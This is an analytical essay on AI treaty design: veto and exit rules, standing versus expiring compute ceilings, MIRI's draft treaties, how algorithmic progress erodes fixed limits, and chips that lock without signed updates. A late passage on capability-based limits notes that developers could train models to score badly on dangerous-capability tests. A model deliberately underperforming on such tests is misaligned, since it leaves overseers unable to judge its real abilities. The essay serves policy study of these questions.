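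The default is still restrictive, because the duties will start in December 2027 unless Parliament and the Council postpone them again. But companies that expect another delay may put off preparing, and if enough do, they will have a stronger case for delay.

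## How a lasting restriction affects the decision to join or leave

Once a treaty is in force, its text sets the default. Until then, the default is no restriction, and the United States or China could keep it that way by staying out.

A government deciding whether to join has to consider whether it will still want the restriction later, as well as whether it wants it now. If it changes its mind, another member may refuse to lift the restriction. Fear of this can stop governments from adopting a restriction that all of them currently want.

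### A ban that both states want today

Suppose that States A and B both want a ban on large training runs. The ban is worth 2 to each of them today, compared with having no ban. Tomorrow it will still be worth 2 to B, but A is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 8 from it. A might lose 8 if, for example, researchers have found a safe way to train large models and A's companies are best placed to use it. B would veto a repeal in either case.

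| Terms of the ban | If it stays useful to A | If it becomes harmful to A | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing, and B vetoes repeal** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 − 8 = −6 | −1 |
| **Expiring, and renewed only when useful to both** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| **Expiring, and B blocks every renewal** | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |

A gets 0 by staying out, which is more than it would get under the standing ban, so it refuses to join. There is then no ban, even today, when both states want one. A would join if the ban had an expiry date, even if it expected B to block a useful renewal in the hope of a concession.

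B's reverse veto leaves B worse off here. A standing ban would be worth 4 to B if A joined, but A won't join under one, so B gets nothing. An expiring ban that the two states renew when it suits both is worth 3 to B. B could promise to allow a repeal if the ban became harmful to A, but A would have little reason to believe the promise, because B would gain 2 by breaking it. With an end date, A doesn't have to rely on B's promise, because B can't prolong the ban without A's vote.

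B could also pay A to accept a standing ban. A payment of more than 1 would be enough, and B could afford up to 4. But the two states would together gain only 3, compared with 6 from the expiring ban, because A would sometimes lose 8 under the standing ban while B gained 2.

A standing ban can still be better for A if A is unlikely to regret it and can't rely on B to renew an expiring one. If the chance of regret were 10% instead of 50%, the standing ban would be worth 3 to A. An expiring ban would be worth 3.8 if B always agreed to a useful renewal, but only 2 if B never did. A would prefer the standing ban if it expected B to agree less than about 56% of the time.

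A failed renewal also does little harm in the example, where A loses only 2. If the ban were preventing a catastrophe, letting it lapse could do far more harm than keeping it after it was no longer useful.

### When each decision becomes the next default

Members of a lasting agency would face this choice repeatedly, because any ceiling they adopted without an end date would be the default at the next vote. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, found that players in this position disagree more often than they would with a default fixed in advance. Under some conditions, players who care enough about the future never agree, even if their preferences are very similar.

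Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 working paper of the same title gives the example of a recession. All parties may want more public spending for a year or two, but fiscal conservatives may refuse because they expect others to veto cuts once the economy recovers. In the model, two players choose between a strict and a loose policy in every period, and the existing policy stays unless both vote to change it. Events push both players' preferences in the same direction, but one player always leans further towards the loose policy than the other.

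In one numerical case, both players prefer the loose policy on average, one strongly and the other only slightly. They prefer different policies in 34% of periods but vote differently in 77%. The default matters only when they disagree, and whenever they do, the less enthusiastic player wants the strict policy. That player therefore defends the strict policy as the default, sometimes voting for it even when the loose one would suit both better at the time. The other player likewise resists tightening even when both would benefit. Because each expects the other to resist change, a favourable default looks likely to last, which makes it more worth defending.

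A rule meant to protect a ban by making it harder to repeal can discourage members from adopting it. Suppose three members vote on a ban that the middle member wants in 31% of periods. If a simple majority can both adopt and repeal the ban, it is in force 31% of the time. If adopting it takes two votes but repealing it takes all three, the ban would be in force 45% of the time if members ignored the future. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, members look ahead, and the middle member hardly ever agrees to adopt the ban because it may be unable to repeal it later. The ban is then in force only 0.04% of the time.

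That figure comes from a case chosen to show how large the effect can be, in which the middle member usually opposes the ban. The players also can't pay each other, though governments sometimes can. But the direction of the effect is a problem for anyone who hopes to adopt a ban during a scare and then make it permanent.

If the default is fixed in advance, the current vote doesn't weaken anyone's position in later votes, so the players vote for what suits them now. Dziuda and Loeper see this as an argument for clauses that end a policy on a set date, and mention treaties as one application of their model. They also expect conflict over the choice of default, since players who benefit from different defaults may want different rules.

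### When permanence helps

Permanent policies do better than ones that need regular renewal in the model in *Mandatory versus discretionary spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014). Two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to themselves. Spending on the public good either continues until they agree to change it or needs a new decision each period. The parties spend more on the public good when the spending is permanent. Before knowing who will hold power, both parties prefer permanent spending if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

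A lasting restriction has the advantage of protecting against changes of power. The size of a programme that lapses by default depends on who is in charge that year. A standing compute ceiling could similarly protect both countries from a single administration in Washington that took AI risks less seriously than those before and after it. An expiring ceiling might lapse under that administration.

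The 2014 model assumes that the value of the public good doesn't change. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, let it change and found that permanent programmes then perform worse, because spending either gets stuck at its old level or depends on which party makes the next proposal. Spending also depends on who makes the next proposal when all programmes are temporary.

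Combining the two kinds of programme works better. If both parties know they will want less spending later, they can make the lower amount permanent and add a temporary supplement. The AI equivalent would be a loose permanent ceiling and a stricter temporary one, much like the compromise suggested by the krill limits. The theory supports this compromise most clearly when governments can predict how their needs will change.

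If they can't, Bowen and colleagues recommend a permanent rule whose effect depends on circumstances. In the United States, for instance, high unemployment can trigger longer unemployment benefits without a new vote. In their model, the parties choose an efficient rule of this kind at the start and never replace it, because no later change would benefit both.

In the two-period example, a ban that ended automatically once it became harmful to A would be worth 3 to A. B couldn't block a useful renewal because there would be no renewal vote. But governments can measure unemployment far more easily than they can tell whether large models have become safe.

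### Bargaining with a veto player in the laboratory

A veto can also affect countries that don't have one. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees of three in which one member has a veto and each decision becomes the default for the next round. The theory predicts that the veto player will gradually take everything. Because a larger share for the veto player today weakens the other two members in every later round, they can demand extra in return for their votes and so resist for a while.

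Nunnari tested this on 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, in eight sessions. In each round, a committee of three divided 60 tokens, worth $2 in total. The computer chose the initial division at random. Each member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one, and it passed if the veto player and at least one other member voted for it. Otherwise, the previous division applied again.

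After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 75% in half the sessions and 50% in the others, so players in the 75% sessions had more reason to think about the future.

The veto players' share of the tokens rose over time, but more slowly in games that were likely to last longer. A veto player who held at least two thirds of the tokens still did in the next round 98% of the time in the longer games and 97% in the shorter ones. The other players demanded more tokens in return for their votes. When a veto player's proposal passed, the other player who gained most from it received about 9 tokens more than under the default in the longer games and 6 more in the shorter ones.

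The students were fairer, or more cautious, than the theory predicts. Divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter of the tokens survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in the longer games and 55% of the time in the shorter ones. In theory, these divisions should have broken down at once.

Dividing tokens, as players did in the experiment, is a pure conflict of interest, whereas governments may share an interest in preventing an AI disaster. The experiment is therefore most relevant to how an agency would divide things such as computing quotas, inspection duties or access to approved models. India or Brazil might accept a fair initial division and then gradually lose their shares to the United States and China in later votes. In a simplified version of the theory with several veto players, those players together still end up with everything. One possible protection is to let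 only members without a veto make proposals. In Nunnari's model, a single veto player then never gets more than its initial share.

### End dates in real treaties

Governments often protect themselves by limiting how long an agreement lasts. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, concluded between 1925 and 2004. Most had an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

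*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a 2005 article by Koremenos, explains end dates in agreements as a form of insurance. States may refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change what they get from an agreement. They should therefore choose end dates more often when the future is less certain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is expensive. Koremenos's sample strongly supports these predictions.

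The clearest example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which Koremenos (2019) discusses in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both groups could sign because the agreement had an end date, when they could renegotiate the quotas. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement. Koremenos thinks the United States, which joined mainly to keep Latin America on its side in the Cold War, would probably have refused an agreement with no end date.

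This is the same reasoning as in the two-period example, though a gap between coffee agreements would have done less lasting harm than a gap between AI agreements might.

Koremenos's sample includes only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because the proposed agreement had no end date. The link between uncertainty and end dates is good evidence that governments worry about being trapped, but weaker evidence that an end date would have made any particular negotiation succeed.

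The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a compromise. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but countries that would forgo nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, resisted. The treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could also start with a fixed term, though either power could then end it by vetoing the extension.

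In Koremenos's sample of treaties, 19% have an escape clause, which lets members suspend their obligations in an emergency, and 70% have a withdrawal clause, which lets them leave altogether. The opening chapter of Koremenos's book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, notes that if a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the default in international law is a presumption that its members have no right to withdraw.

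### What leaving costs

The students in Nunnari's experiment couldn't leave their committees, but states can usually leave a treaty. A veto can therefore entrench a restriction only while its opponents would rather stay than leave. In an agency with two member states, a free right to leave would be much like an end date, because either state could stop the ban whenever it liked. The main difference is that a government has to act openly to leave, whereas it can let an expiring ban end by doing nothing.

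In the two-period example, suppose A can leave the standing ban at a cost of *c*. If the ban becomes harmful, A leaves as long as *c* is less than 8, and loses *c* instead of 8. Joining is then worth

2 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5*c* = 3 − *c*/2,

so A joins if *c* is below 6. At a cost of 7, A would leave a harmful ban, but it would not have joined in the first place.

If the penalty for leaving is too small, A might abandon even a useful ban. Suppose A could gain 5 tomorrow by leaving first and training a large model before B reacted, but gets only 2 by staying. The penalty then has to be above 3 to keep A in and below 6 for A to be willing to join. If the head start were worth 9, the penalty would have to be above 7 to keep A in, and A would not join under a penalty that large.

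A notice period helps because it gives B time to respond. If a year's notice reduced the value of A's head start from 9 to 4, any penalty for leaving between 2 and 6 would work. The drawback is that A has to endure a harmful ban for another year. But without notice, the head start keeps its full value, so the penalty has to be much higher to have the same effect.

Exit clauses are more common where members have less control over decisions. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that 41% of organisations that decide unanimously have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state. The figure is 77% where votes are weighted, usually in favour of powerful states. When governments were designing the IMF, an adviser to the US State Department argued that small countries'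 right to leave "acts as a brake" on how large countries use their votes.

Daßler and colleagues conclude that vetoes and exit clauses are substitutes, since both protect a state from decisions it dislikes. A veto is less of a substitute when the state dislikes a standing restriction, because a veto can't lift it. The United States and China would therefore have reason to demand an exit clause in an AI treaty even if both had vetoes.

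Daßler and colleagues also find that exit clauses don't make withdrawal more likely. This is encouraging, though a government determined to leave may do so with or without a clause. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave, since those departures do the most damage. But such penalties could also deter powerful states from joining, and an AI treaty needs those states most.

### Japan's departure from the Whaling Commission

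Japan stayed in the International Whaling Commission for 37 years after the vote for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Permits to catch whales for research made the ban bearable. The American threat to Japan's fishing rights in US waters also discouraged it from leaving, until the United States reserved those fisheries for its own boats.

In 2018 the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling, and that December Japan announced that it would leave. The whaling convention requires only about six months' notice. Japan's membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began hunting commercially the next day.

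The minority that protected the moratorium lost the country it most wanted to restrain when Japan left. The outcome for whales was still mixed, because Japan's total catch fell by roughly half. Outside the convention, Japan could no longer use research permits to justify its Antarctic hunt, so it stopped whaling there and now hunts only in its own waters. The moratorium continued for the remaining members, and Japan's whaling gave them no reason to start their own.

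A compute ceiling would be less likely to survive the departure of a major power. If China left and began training larger models, the United States would have strong reasons to do the same. Scher and colleagues mention a closer parallel, the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later announced that it would also stop observing the treaty's limits. Either power in a two-member agency could therefore end the whole restriction by leaving, however its rival used its veto.

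### Leaving under MIRI's drafts

MIRI's two draft treaties would make leaving extremely burdensome. A state may withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, a standard condition in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must give up the means of building dangerous AI. It has to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it would still be exposed to the Protective Actions the drafts allow, including military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found little precedent for these demands.

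A state that complied with the restriction would be worse off than a member, because members can keep using their chips under supervision. In the two-period example, this makes the loss from leaving greater than 8. A would stay even under a harmful ban, so joining would again be worth −1.

Smaller countries might have to join anyway. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and both drafts allow strikes against non-members. Once the United States and China had joined, a third country could no longer preserve the original default by staying out. If staying out were worth −3 to that country, it would join and accept a ban worth −1.

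Such a country would have little protection under the coalition draft. Despite what MIRI's commentary says about support from the parties, the article on amendments lets the two-member council change the treaty without a vote by the other parties. A third country couldn't block an amendment or leave with its chips, so it would lack both of the safeguards that Daßler and colleagues describe.

The terms would constrain the United States and China less than other countries. If either government decided to build larger models, it would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first, and only the other could try to force it to. The clause might still make joining harder. Treaties need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, and senators would have to approve one that required the country to give up its AI industry if it left.

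Milder terms could retain the notice period but let the departing state keep its chips. Inspectors could stay in its data centres for the full 12 months to confirm that it hadn't started a prohibited training run. The other power would have the same year to prepare, which would shrink the departing state's head start, and a government that came to regret the ban would know it could leave. The danger is that both powers might be racing each other a year later.

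MIRI wants strict exit terms because it fears that governments will leave. But a government that shared MIRI's view of the danger wouldn't expect to want to leave, so it would see little downside in strict terms. The terms would mainly deter governments that were still unsure about the danger from joining, possibly including the two that the treaty needs most.

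## What happens to a fixed compute limit as AI methods improve

A government that dislikes a compute ceiling may not need to leave the treaty. It can stay, veto any tightening and wait, because a fixed ceiling constrains AI capabilities less as training methods improve.

### A ceiling of 10²⁴ after four years

The coalition draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 3⁴ = 81 over four years. After four years, a developer just under the ceiling could train a model that would have taken 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began. To hold the permitted capability constant, the members would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

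If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites, would need two years to train that model today but only about a week after those gains.

Better chips also make evasion cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together with better methods, this cuts the price of a given capability by a factor of almost four each year. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* points out that compute limits would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

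### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the analysis covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the necessary computation halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) explains why such figures are uncertain. One method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell. Few models qualify at each level, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold efficiency gain per year.

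The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives about six. But they could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from one to 50.

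Other estimates differ as widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets only 1.6× when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, gets its 60× by averaging across capability levels with subjective weights. The median of Scher's estimates is 16×.

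| Yearly gain | After four years, 10²⁴ FLOP does what once took | Ceiling that would hold capability constant | Time until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.6×** (Gundlach) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 9.8 years |
| **3×** (Scher and colleagues) | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| **6×** (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| **10×** (Epoch AI) | 10²⁸ | 10²⁰ | 2 years |

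All these rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and a ceiling would stop that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could explain less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10²³.

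The capabilities possible under a low ceiling could also rise faster than average, because developers can train small models on the output of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Many models above MIRI's ceiling already exist, and its draft would let people keep running them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where a ceiling would keep everyone. Training on larger models' output would help less once the small models had caught up with them.

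A threefold gain is therefore a reasonable figure for illustration, but drafters who relied on it could easily be wrong in either direction.

### Computation spent on using a model

A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved some test results as much as the Transformer had, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Part of that gain came from additional training, which would count toward the limit, and part came from longer answers, which would not.

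Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the world's chips had grown only 2.6-fold.

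*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten if they use ten to a hundred times more compute to train it. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP by using ten times more compute per task. This would help only with tasks that benefit from longer reasoning.

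MIRI's coalition draft would let the council limit the yearly production of AI chips, which would slow this growth. But either power could veto a limit, and its companies could then compensate for the restrictions on training by using more compute to run their models.

### Waiting for the ceiling to loosen

Suppose a standing ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is in force, and State A would ideally have 10²⁷ and State B 10²⁵, as in the earlier examples. Assume also that both governments care about what models can do, and that they chose these numbers with today's methods in mind. If methods improve threefold a year, after about two years the ceiling will allow models as capable as A originally wanted. In effect, the ceiling will then be two powers of ten above B's ideal instead of one. A can get this result without conceding anything, as long as it vetoes every proposal to tighten the ceiling.

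If the states wait much longer, the ceiling becomes too loose even for A. It then lies outside the gridlock range, and both states want to tighten it. After four years, A would accept a ceiling as low as about 1.5 × 10²⁴ rather than keep the old one. Waiting therefore helps A only for a while, unless A wants no limit at all.

Better safety methods have the opposite effect. If researchers learned to train and check more capable models reliably, an old ceiling could become needlessly strict, and B could keep it in place by refusing to raise it. Suppose training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, and the level of capability that people can handle safely, measured by the compute it would have taken with the original methods, grows by a factor of *s*. The right ceiling then changes by a factor of *s*/*g* each year. If *g* is three and safety doesn't improve, the ceiling should fall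 to a third. If *s* is also three, the old ceiling happens to stay right, and if *s* is nine, the ceiling should triple.

Governments would probably disagree more about *s* than about *g*, because estimating *s* requires judging which risks are acceptable as well as measuring progress. Meanwhile, efficiency gains would make the compute limit less restrictive whether or not safety had improved.

### A ceiling that falls on a schedule

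A treaty could divide the compute ceiling by three every year unless powers A and B both agreed otherwise. A would then need B's consent to stop the cuts, so B's veto would protect a roughly constant level of capability instead of a fixed amount of compute.

The schedule works only if the drafters correctly guess how fast methods will improve. If methods improved tenfold a year, then after four years the permitted models would match ones that once took 123 times the original ceiling. If they improved only 1.6-fold a year, the ceiling would by then be about 12 times too strict. Both states would have to agree to correct the schedule, and one of them would usually benefit from the mistake.

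The treaty could instead tie each cut to a yearly measurement of how much compute the best known method needs to reach a fixed test score. But companies could hide their best methods, and a government that wanted a looser limit would have little reason to expose them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary. MIRI's draft would help by requiring developers to show inspectors their training code for every run above 10²² FLOP. Even an accurate schedule would eventually lower the limit to levels that inspectors couldn't enforce.

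### Letting officials change the number

Under MIRI's coalition draft, the agency's technical body could test models trained below the compute limit and propose new thresholds based on the results. Either power could still veto a lasting change, which would keep the old limit in place even as better methods allowed more capable models to be trained under it.

The European Union's AI Act lets officials revise its compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may exceed the threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

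The threshold dates from 2023. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train then would take about 4 × 10²³ today, far below the threshold. But the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the threshold also no longer singles out the most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

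The same threshold is thus too high to mark the capabilities of 2023 and too low to mark the current frontier. The Act favours the frontier as the standard, since it requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An international agency would also have to decide whether its ceiling should track a fixed level of danger or the frontier.

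The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so no single government has a veto. But by April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although governments and experts had asked for one.

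An AI agency could adopt a similar rule, under which the technical body's changes stand unless both powers reject them. Either power could then keep the body's latest compute limit in force, rather than the treaty's original one. Both would fight harder over who ran the body and what evidence it used, and they might accept the rule only if it capped each change, for instance at a factor of three a year.

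### Limits based on tested capability

The European Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of larger models. A treaty could go further and ban any model that passes certain tests, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. Better training methods wouldn't loosen such a limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but chose compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict capabilities. Someone could steal a finished model even if it fails a test. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing models during training.

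Companies now train models to score well on tests, but under a capability limit they would want their models to score badly. Scores also depend on how testers phrase their questions and how much computation they let the model use, so a new way of prompting can reveal abilities in an old model that earlier tests missed. A single overall score could also miss a model that is dangerously good at one task and mediocre at the rest. Ho and colleagues found that some companies' models do better at programming than their overall scores predict, and worse at interpreting images.

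If researchers discovered a new dangerous ability, a government whose companies had built models with that ability could veto adding a test for it to the list. The limit would then fall behind the evidence, much as a compute ceiling falls behind as methods improve.

### Limits on research

MIRI's coalition draft is meant to stop this drift by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. For any run above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. New techniques would be excluded by default, and either power could veto adding one. Here the veto would help preserve the ceiling's effect on AI capabilities as well as its numerical value.

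Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But the draft permits research on specific applications, which could conceal more general work, and experiments below 10²² FLOP need no approval. People could also use existing AI models to help find better methods. A single discovery, the Transformer, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of progress at MIRI's assumed rate. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, small secret experiments would be less likely to find them.

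The approved list could also hold back safety improvements. A technique that made large models easier to control would need both powers' approval too, so a government that wanted to keep the compute limit could block an improvement that would justify raising it.

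## Chips that stop working when the veto holders cannot agree

A treaty's default limits developers only if governments enforce it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the default into AI chips. The chips would run only under rules signed by a group of major states, and would stop if those states failed to agree on the next rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal. Nobody has deployed such a system.

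### The update cycle

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the device as a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor reads everything going in and out and can block the chip. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip.

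The guarantee processor can simply report, for instance by certifying that a company trained a model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. It can also enforce rules, such as a compute ceiling. The states that sign the rules are called approvers, and in the basic version enforcement works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds each approver's public key into the guarantee processor, which can then recognise that approver's digital signature.
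2. To change the rules, every approver signs a software update. The processor rejects an update if any signature is missing.
3. Each update has a limited life, for example three months, which a clock in the device measures.
4. If that time runs out and the owner hasn't installed a valid successor, the chip locks.

The design uses permission that expires rather than a "stop" signal, because whoever holds the chip could keep a stop signal from reaching it. Nobody can gain by blocking a permission, and the owner can deliver it by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

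If chips lose their permission to compute when the veto holders cannot agree, deadlock causes a halt that nobody has to order or police. This reverses the bargaining advantage created by a compute ceiling that expires. Once such a ceiling lapses, developers can train what they like, so a government with a large AI industry gains from waiting. A halt would hurt that government more than one with a small AI industry, so the government with the smaller industry could demand more for its signature, as in other hold-out bargaining.

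How long each update lasts also limits how fast the approvers can tighten a rule. Suppose an update takes effect on 1 January and lasts three months. If the approvers discover a new danger and agree on a stricter rule on 10 January, an owner can still ignore the new rule until the end of March. Shorter updates would reduce this delay but would create more deadlines and more chances of an accidental halt.

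### Who can halt the chips and who can prevent it

Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old rules when they can't all agree on new ones. The number of signatures an extension needs decides what a deadlock does. With three approvers, and with all three still needed for any new rule, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can force a halt by refusing | Who can keep outdated rules alive |
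|---|---|---|
| **One** | Only all three together | Any one |
| **Two** | Any two | Any two |
| **Three** | Any one | Only all three together |

If an extension needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *k* approvers can keep the old rules in force and any *n* − *k* + 1 can force a halt. Raising *k* therefore makes it harder to extend the old rules and easier to force a halt.

If one signature is enough to extend the rules, they behave like a standing restriction. An approver that prefers a loose ceiling can extend it forever, however alarming the new evidence. It could also agree to a stricter rule and then cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed.

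Chips could report which version they are running, but a government might claim that some had gone missing in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and can't issue two conflicting permissions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

If an extension needs all three signatures, any approver can stop the world's compliant AI chips by not signing. This creates a hostage problem, because an approver could refuse to sign until it got trade concessions or a rival's technology.

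Aarne and Petrie suggest a majority as one possible threshold. With three approvers, no single one could then force a halt, but two could still threaten the third. If the only approvers are the United States and China, the threshold must either let each of them keep the old rules in force alone or let each of them force a halt. A third approver, perhaps a bloc of smaller states signing together, would allow a middle option, but it would also decide every dispute between the two powers over an extension. Governments that insisted on a veto would probably resist that.

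### An approver that has freed its own chips

A shared update offers some protection against hostage-taking because an approver can't lock its rivals' chips without locking its own. That protection disappears if a state finds a way around the lock. It could then stop everyone else's chips by refusing every update and extension, while its own kept running.

A lower threshold for extensions helps only partly. If one signature is enough for an extension, the others can keep their chips running, but only under the old rules. The state that has escaped can still veto any new rule that would let the others catch up.

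Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of an AI race to ask when cheating pays. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at zero. If winning is worth *v*, the race has a chance *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the first to cheat otherwise wins with probability *w*, cheating pays when

*v*(1 − *d*)*w* > 1.

With *v* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state has reason to cheat only if its chance of winning, *w*, is above about 74%. If the chips only report what they do, a rival that detects cheating can respond at once, so *w* stays near 50% and cheating is worth about 0.68. If the rival's chips are locked and the cheating state's are not, *w* might be 90%, and cheating would be worth about 1.2.

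The inputs are guesses, and the model probably understates the temptation to race, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. But the model still gives a good reason to hesitate about automatic enforcement. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, if it dealt with the risks that motivated it. An enforced agreement could do better if even a brief violation might give a state a decisive advantage, because there would be no time to respond to a report.

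### The case for a power to halt

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the power to halt instead of trying to remove it. AI development could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so arguably it should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power often. Its main effect would be to let a state that was falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin, and calls it "akin to distributing a veto".

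The argument is more convincing for new training runs than for chips already in use. Requiring consent before a company trains a much more capable model protects other countries from a new risk, but nobody is safer if a hospital's existing software shuts down because two governments disagree about a training rule.

### Softer defaults

A chip whose rules had expired could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, if its connections to other computers are too slow for it to be used as part of a larger one. Larger clusters could still run approved work, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation.

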